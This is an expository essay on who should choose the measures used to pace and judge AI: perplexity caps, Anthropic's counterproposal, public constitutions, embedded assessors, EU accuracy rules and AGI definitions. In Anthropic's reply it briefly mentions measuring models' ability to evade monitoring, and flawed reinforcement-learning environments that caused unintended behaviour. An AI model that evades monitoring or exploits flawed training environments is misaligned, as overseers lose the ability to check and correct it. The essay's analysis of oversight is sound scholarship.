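A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the *loss*. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, has a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

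Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training one good predictor on a very large amount of data. If that is right, a single number tracks the source of most other abilities. The argument for letting developers choose the measure is that they know which quantities matter, have the figures, and can act on them long before a parliament could. OpenAI published its own losses even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

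However, OpenAI calculated these losses on its internal source code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed the figures but pointed out that scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although anyone who had used both would see more than a slight improvement.

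### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

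Kaplan also thinks a company could easily get round the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. A company that obeyed the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

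Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides independent evidence for the first drawback. It covers reasoning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and measures their ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doesn't know whether this would hold at companies such as OpenAI, where a cap would send more money and talent into the later stages of training. The result was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of source code may matter less than it seems.

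One mathematical objection to using perplexity is less serious in practice than in theory. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower (better) perplexity, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models each make 100 predictions, with two possible tokens each time. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.51 every time, so its top choice is always right, but its perplexity is 1.96. The second gives the right token 0.99 on 90 occasions and 0.4 on the other ten, so it is wrong ten times, yet its perplexity is only 1.11. Models this different would be easy to tell apart by other means.

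In the textbook's terms, perplexity lacks independence in content. It describes the state of one component partway through a particular method of construction, rather than anything a finished system does in the world. A researcher who built capable AI without pretraining on text would have no perplexity to report. Kaplan would keep loss but add three measures: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last resembles a quantity in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September proposal to publish the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

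These measures also come from a company with a stake in the outcome. Suppose one company gets most of its progress from pretraining and another from reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would hold back the first much more than the second, while a cap on overall ability would affect both equally. Each company would have a commercial reason to prefer a different measure, though that wouldn't make its arguments wrong. Anyone with the figures can check whether o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but the companies own most of the figures.

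Neither company has authority over the other beyond what the other agrees to. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They concede that developers don't have the right to settle the matter alone, since they say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't identify who would speak for society.

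### Twenty-five mathematicians

Professions have long decided for themselves what counts as good work. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous ones as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

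Few people needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s mattered mainly because it established a deep connection between elliptic curves and modular forms that other mathematicians could build on. If a machine had confirmed the theorem with a proof that nobody could learn from, a benchmark would have recorded the same success. Scoring Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner by the weight of dirt it collects has a similar fault. For most of the history of vacuum cleaners, collecting dirt meant cleaning the floor, just as solving famous problems meant understanding more mathematics when only people could solve them.

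But mathematicians aren't the only people who use mathematics. An engineer checking whether an encryption method is safe may care much more about whether a theorem is true than about whether its proof is illuminating. Patients, too, have purposes that physicians can't define for them. And although a Fields Medal is evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, it doesn't make its holder a representative of other mathematicians, let alone of the public that pays for much of their work.

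The medallists' claim is more convincing if it concerns the rewards that mathematicians control. Journals can reject a correct proof that explains nothing, and universities can decide which achievements to appoint people for. No company has a right to those rewards, but a company can still solve famous problems for publicity, or because correct proofs are useful to its customers, without asking the profession.

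Understanding is also much harder to score than a proof. One could count how often other mathematicians use a proof's ideas to establish something new, but this would take years, and the count would depend on which subjects were fashionable. One could instead ask mathematicians to explain the proof to their students and then test the students. The medallists can be right that the present measure misses something without providing another. But until somebody does, companies can easily keep using the one they have.

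### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Another principle gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it, whether or not they know much about the subject. People who use a chatbot know some of what they need from it better than anyone else does. The lay users, for example, asked for dietary advice to include affordable food.

Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. Anthropic trains its models partly with a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers, so the constitution serves as a performance measure during training. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing one.

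The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that were popular in both. They merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements in the form that training required. For example, a statement that the AI should not say racist or sexist things became an instruction to choose the least racist and sexist response.

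About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language understanding, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This is good evidence that a company can let outsiders write part of a measure without making the product worse.

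The method left out statements that divided people. It rejected one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because each appealed to one group much more than the other. The resulting model still has to answer questions about taxes and vaccination, where those principles conflict, so something other than the public's vote determines its answers.

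Consultation also leaves the framing with the developer. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, ranked kinds of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She put consultation halfway up, in a section she called tokenism, because nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. On the highest rungs, citizens hold some of the power to decide. In the 2023 experiment, participants chose among principles for a chatbot, but the organisers chose the participants, the voting method, the threshold for agreement and the final wording, and nobody asked whether the company should build the chatbot. Anthropic also decided what to do with the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

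The experiment could move up Arnstein's ladder without requiring the public to write code. Anthropic might promise in advance to adopt any principle that four-fifths of each group supported, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Participants might also vote on what the next consultation should cover. A thousand Americans would still poorly represent everyone else who uses the model.

### Assessors inside the companies

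Independent assessors are supposed to have less stake in the result than developers and more expertise than the public. Their authority depends on the access terms companies set. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to its employees'. It likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

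METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms work in practice. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

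There is a serious reason for the redactions, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress would do harm if competitors learned from it how to speed up. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment. This matters more than it would in a simple test, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently if they could see it.

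Bank examiners act under a law, so a bank can't choose them, limit what they look at or tell them to leave. The comparison with these assessors fails because AI companies invited them. An organisation that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful, even if its staff are honest. A government could remove that pressure by making access compulsory, and its officials could read the unredacted report without passing its secrets on to competitors.

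### What European law leaves open

Governments can bind companies that haven't agreed to anything, and voters can replace the people who made the rules. Companies can also challenge a rule in court, as Dyson did. These are good reasons to give governments the final say on measures that affect many people, but lawmakers usually know too little about a technology to fill in the details.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those that sort job applications, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". It gives no figure and doesn't define how to measure accuracy. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions that come with it.

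Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about 950 people, so it is 95% accurate. Another program finds 45 of the suitable applicants but also lets through 100 unsuitable ones, so it is right about 895 people, or 89.5%. The employer would find the first program useless. A provider who could choose the metric might truthfully report overall accuracy for the first and the share of suitable applicants found, 90%, for the second.

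The Act leaves much of this detail to technical standards. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their committees missed the original 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, in part because the standards weren't ready. The committees draw heavily on experts from industry, partly because those experts know the systems and their employers can pay for their time. Much of the content of a publicly imposed measure therefore comes from the people it will apply to.

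Governments that buy AI also struggle to turn requirements into tests. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined two AI procurement checklists, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, and asked which items experts could verify. They found that monitoring is fairly easy once someone has supplied a specific metric, but that it is much harder to determine what the metric implies about outcomes. For instance, experts can measure how often people disagree when they label traffic photographs, but nobody knows how much disagreement would make a self-driving car unsafe.

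Their discussion of healthcare shows why experts can't close this gap alone. A program may predict patients' healthcare costs without bias, and an official may use its predictions to decide who is most ill. Health services spend less on minority patients who have less access to care, so the program makes these patients look healthier than they are. An expert who checked only the cost predictions would correctly certify them as unbiased. Somebody responsible for the health service has to decide that the program should find sick people rather than expensive ones, and notice when the two differ.

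Governments can at least set up a procedure for correcting such mistakes. Canada's directive took effect in 2019, and the government amended it in 2021 and 2023 after reviews. Shen and colleagues assumed that governments would have enough qualified experts to do the checks, which is optimistic because AI companies want to hire the same people.

### Judging the definitions themselves

If no candidate has both the knowledge and the right to decide, one could examine each proposed measure together with the arrangements around it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) does this for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matter because AGI's arrival may trigger decisions by investors and regulators, as well as terms in contracts. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition meant for public use should let independent, competent evaluators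 settle whether a system meets it, and should resist capture by people with a stake in the answer.

The method has two parts. The first rates the wording of a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Test.** Could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Breadth.** Does the definition require ability across different domains that nobody can change after seeing the results?
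- **Autonomy.** Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Comparison.** Does it say exactly whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability.** Will the rule mean the same thing in later years?

There is no total score, because adding up the ratings would hide the disagreements that the method should reveal.

| Definition of AGI | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
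|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter: does most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches a well-educated adult on psychologists' tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet: learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

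The second part, which has no ratings, is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. A country that adopts a definition ought to know about its author's financial interest, even though that interest doesn't make the definition false. Aguilera Briones calls a country's ability to contest, certify and revise imported definitions *definitional sovereignty*. Under the proposal, a national definition isn't automatically better than a foreign one, since a ministry or a favoured local company could capture a definition just as an American company could.

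Aguilera Briones applied the method to the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first definition in the table could support the claim. The systems did badly on some of the psychologists' tests, such as those of long-term memory, and on the second version of Chollet's ARC test.

The ARC scores are already out of date, because newer systems do far better. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about ability can't settle the dispute by itself, because the definitions measure different things. This is true while they give different answers, but if a system eventually satisfied all five definitions, people could agree that it was AGI even if they still disagreed about which definition was right.

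The proposal hasn't yet passed its own first test, because one person chose the definitions, rated them and applied the method, and nobody has checked whether other competent people would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this. The criteria also suit a public verdict better than an early warning, for which false alarms may be acceptable.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) had such a warning in mind in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want to limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, so they need a rule for which work counts. Like Aguilera Briones, they want experts to agree on how the rule applies and the rule to withstand companies that relabel their work. They observe that counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions perfectly. It would also limit safety research, so they accept a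 more complicated rule that is easier to dispute. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

The audit is useful beyond AGI. Applying it to the proposed limit on perplexity shows that OpenAI wrote the measure, would be bound by it and holds the text needed to calculate its published scores. Altman and Brockman named nobody to certify the results, hear appeals or revise the limits. Some of these gaps are natural in a proposal only days old.
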